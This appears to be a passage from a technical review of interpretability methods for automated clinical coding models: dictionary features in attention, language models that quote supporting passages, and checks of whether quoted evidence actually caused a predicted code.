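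They also gave the model an empty note and increased one feature at a time. With the better of two dictionaries, this switched on 3,681 codes. Random directions switched on just as many, but not the same ones. The links found this way explained 89% of the stop words for the dictionary and 26% for random directions.

The features are often hard for people to understand. A physician and a medical trainee tried to pick out the one unrelated token from groups of five. They succeeded for 49% of the features in one dictionary and 56% in the other, compared with 44% for random directions and the 20% expected from guessing.

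The same team also built a dictionary into the attention layer of a coding model. In the model described by Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *DILA*, a token's attention score for a code is

score = Σₖ fₖ Aₖ

where Aₖ is a learned number that links feature k to the code. Anyone can look up these links and see which concepts attract attention for diabetes, say. Micro-F1 was 54.9%, against 54.6% for a PLM-ICD model that they retrained under the same conditions, so the change cost no accuracy. (The published PLM-ICD, trained with larger batches, had reached 59.6%.)

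Setting a code's links to zero lowered its probability by 0.954 on average and changed no other code. Removing highlighted tokens lowered it by 0.953 but changed many other codes. The links' apparent precision follows from the design, because each code has its own links. Without them, a code's attention is spread evenly over the note, so the test mainly shows that the prediction depended on uneven attention of some kind. The links also explain only the attention weights. The model still averages the original vectors, so the projection, which is the other half of each contribution, remains as opaque as before.

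The links were nevertheless useful for finding mistakes. *DILA* had connected athlete's foot with ovarian cancer, and injections of platelet inhibitors with trisomy disorders, which are chromosomal conditions. When Wu and colleagues removed the wrong links for the injection code, false positives fell from 164 to 158, while false negatives rose from 66 to 68. The gain was very small, but claims that explanations help engineers should be tested this way, by using an explanation to predict what is wrong with a model, changing that part and measuring the result.

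### Language models that quote their evidence

A language model can write out its evidence, so readers don't have to interpret weights. In *From Documents to Spans*, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learns to assign codes to about 200,000 short passages. It then trains on 248 full documents to write out each supporting passage, followed by the code and its official description. When choosing from all of the roughly 70,000 American ICD-10 diagnosis codes, the model reached a micro-F1 of 57.2% on MDACE, compared with 54.8% for PLM-ICD.

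Learning to write the evidence seems to help with coding. In a version trained only on the full documents, micro-F1 rose from 36.8% to 43.9% when the evidence was included. But as with attention, higher accuracy does not show that a particular code came from a particular quotation.

The study's two main figures for its evidence have the same limitation. The first is that 98.9% of the quotations appear word for word in the note. This rules out most invented evidence, a real concern with language models, but it doesn't show that a quotation supports the code it accompanies. For example, "discharged home in stable condition" would pass for any code if it were in the note.

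The second figure is the 74.5% hit rate against passages that people had marked, where a hit requires only one token in common. The rate falls to 54.2% if the shared tokens must make up more than half of all the tokens in the two passages combined. Even a rate of 100% would show only that the model quotes the passages a coder would quote, not that it used them to assign the code.

Having the model write the quotation before the code does not solve this problem. This order allows the quotation to influence the code, but the model can still use the whole note when it writes the code, and it may have selected the diagnosis before it began to quote.

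*KREL* (2026) reports even closer agreement with people. Its system, also built on language models, includes a verifier that returns quotations for each code. For 90.6% of 286 correctly assigned codes on MDACE, at least one quotation contained the words that a coder had marked. The figure excludes wrong codes, for which MDACE has no marked evidence, and a longer quotation is more likely to contain the right words. Like the hit rate, the figure measures agreement with people, not what caused the system to assign a code.

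Finding what caused a prediction requires changing the evidence. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) did this for medical diagnosis, a related but different task, by adding repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased evidence that should not alter the diagnosis. Language models working alone changed between 8.3% and 31.7% of their answers, compared with between 1.1% and 3.8% when a system built around them managed the evidence. The unaided models' answers therefore depended partly on repetition and irrelevant text, which quoting the relevant finding would not reveal. The experiment did not test whether quoted evidence had caused an answer.

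When a clinical coding model quotes a passage from the note to justify a code, the most obvious check is to blank out that passage and run the model again. If the model assigns the same code but quotes a different passage, the note may mention the disease more than once, so one would have to repeat the step until no mention is left.

One could also test the model on the quotation alone. Models usually haven't seen anything like such a fragment in training, but the model in *From Documents to Spans* was trained on 200,000 of them, so the test would be fairer than usual.

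A third check leaves the note intact and changes what the model has written. One would stop the model after it quotes "atrial fibrillation", replace the quotation with "fracture of the left hip", and let the model continue. If it still writes 427.31, the code did not depend on the quotation.
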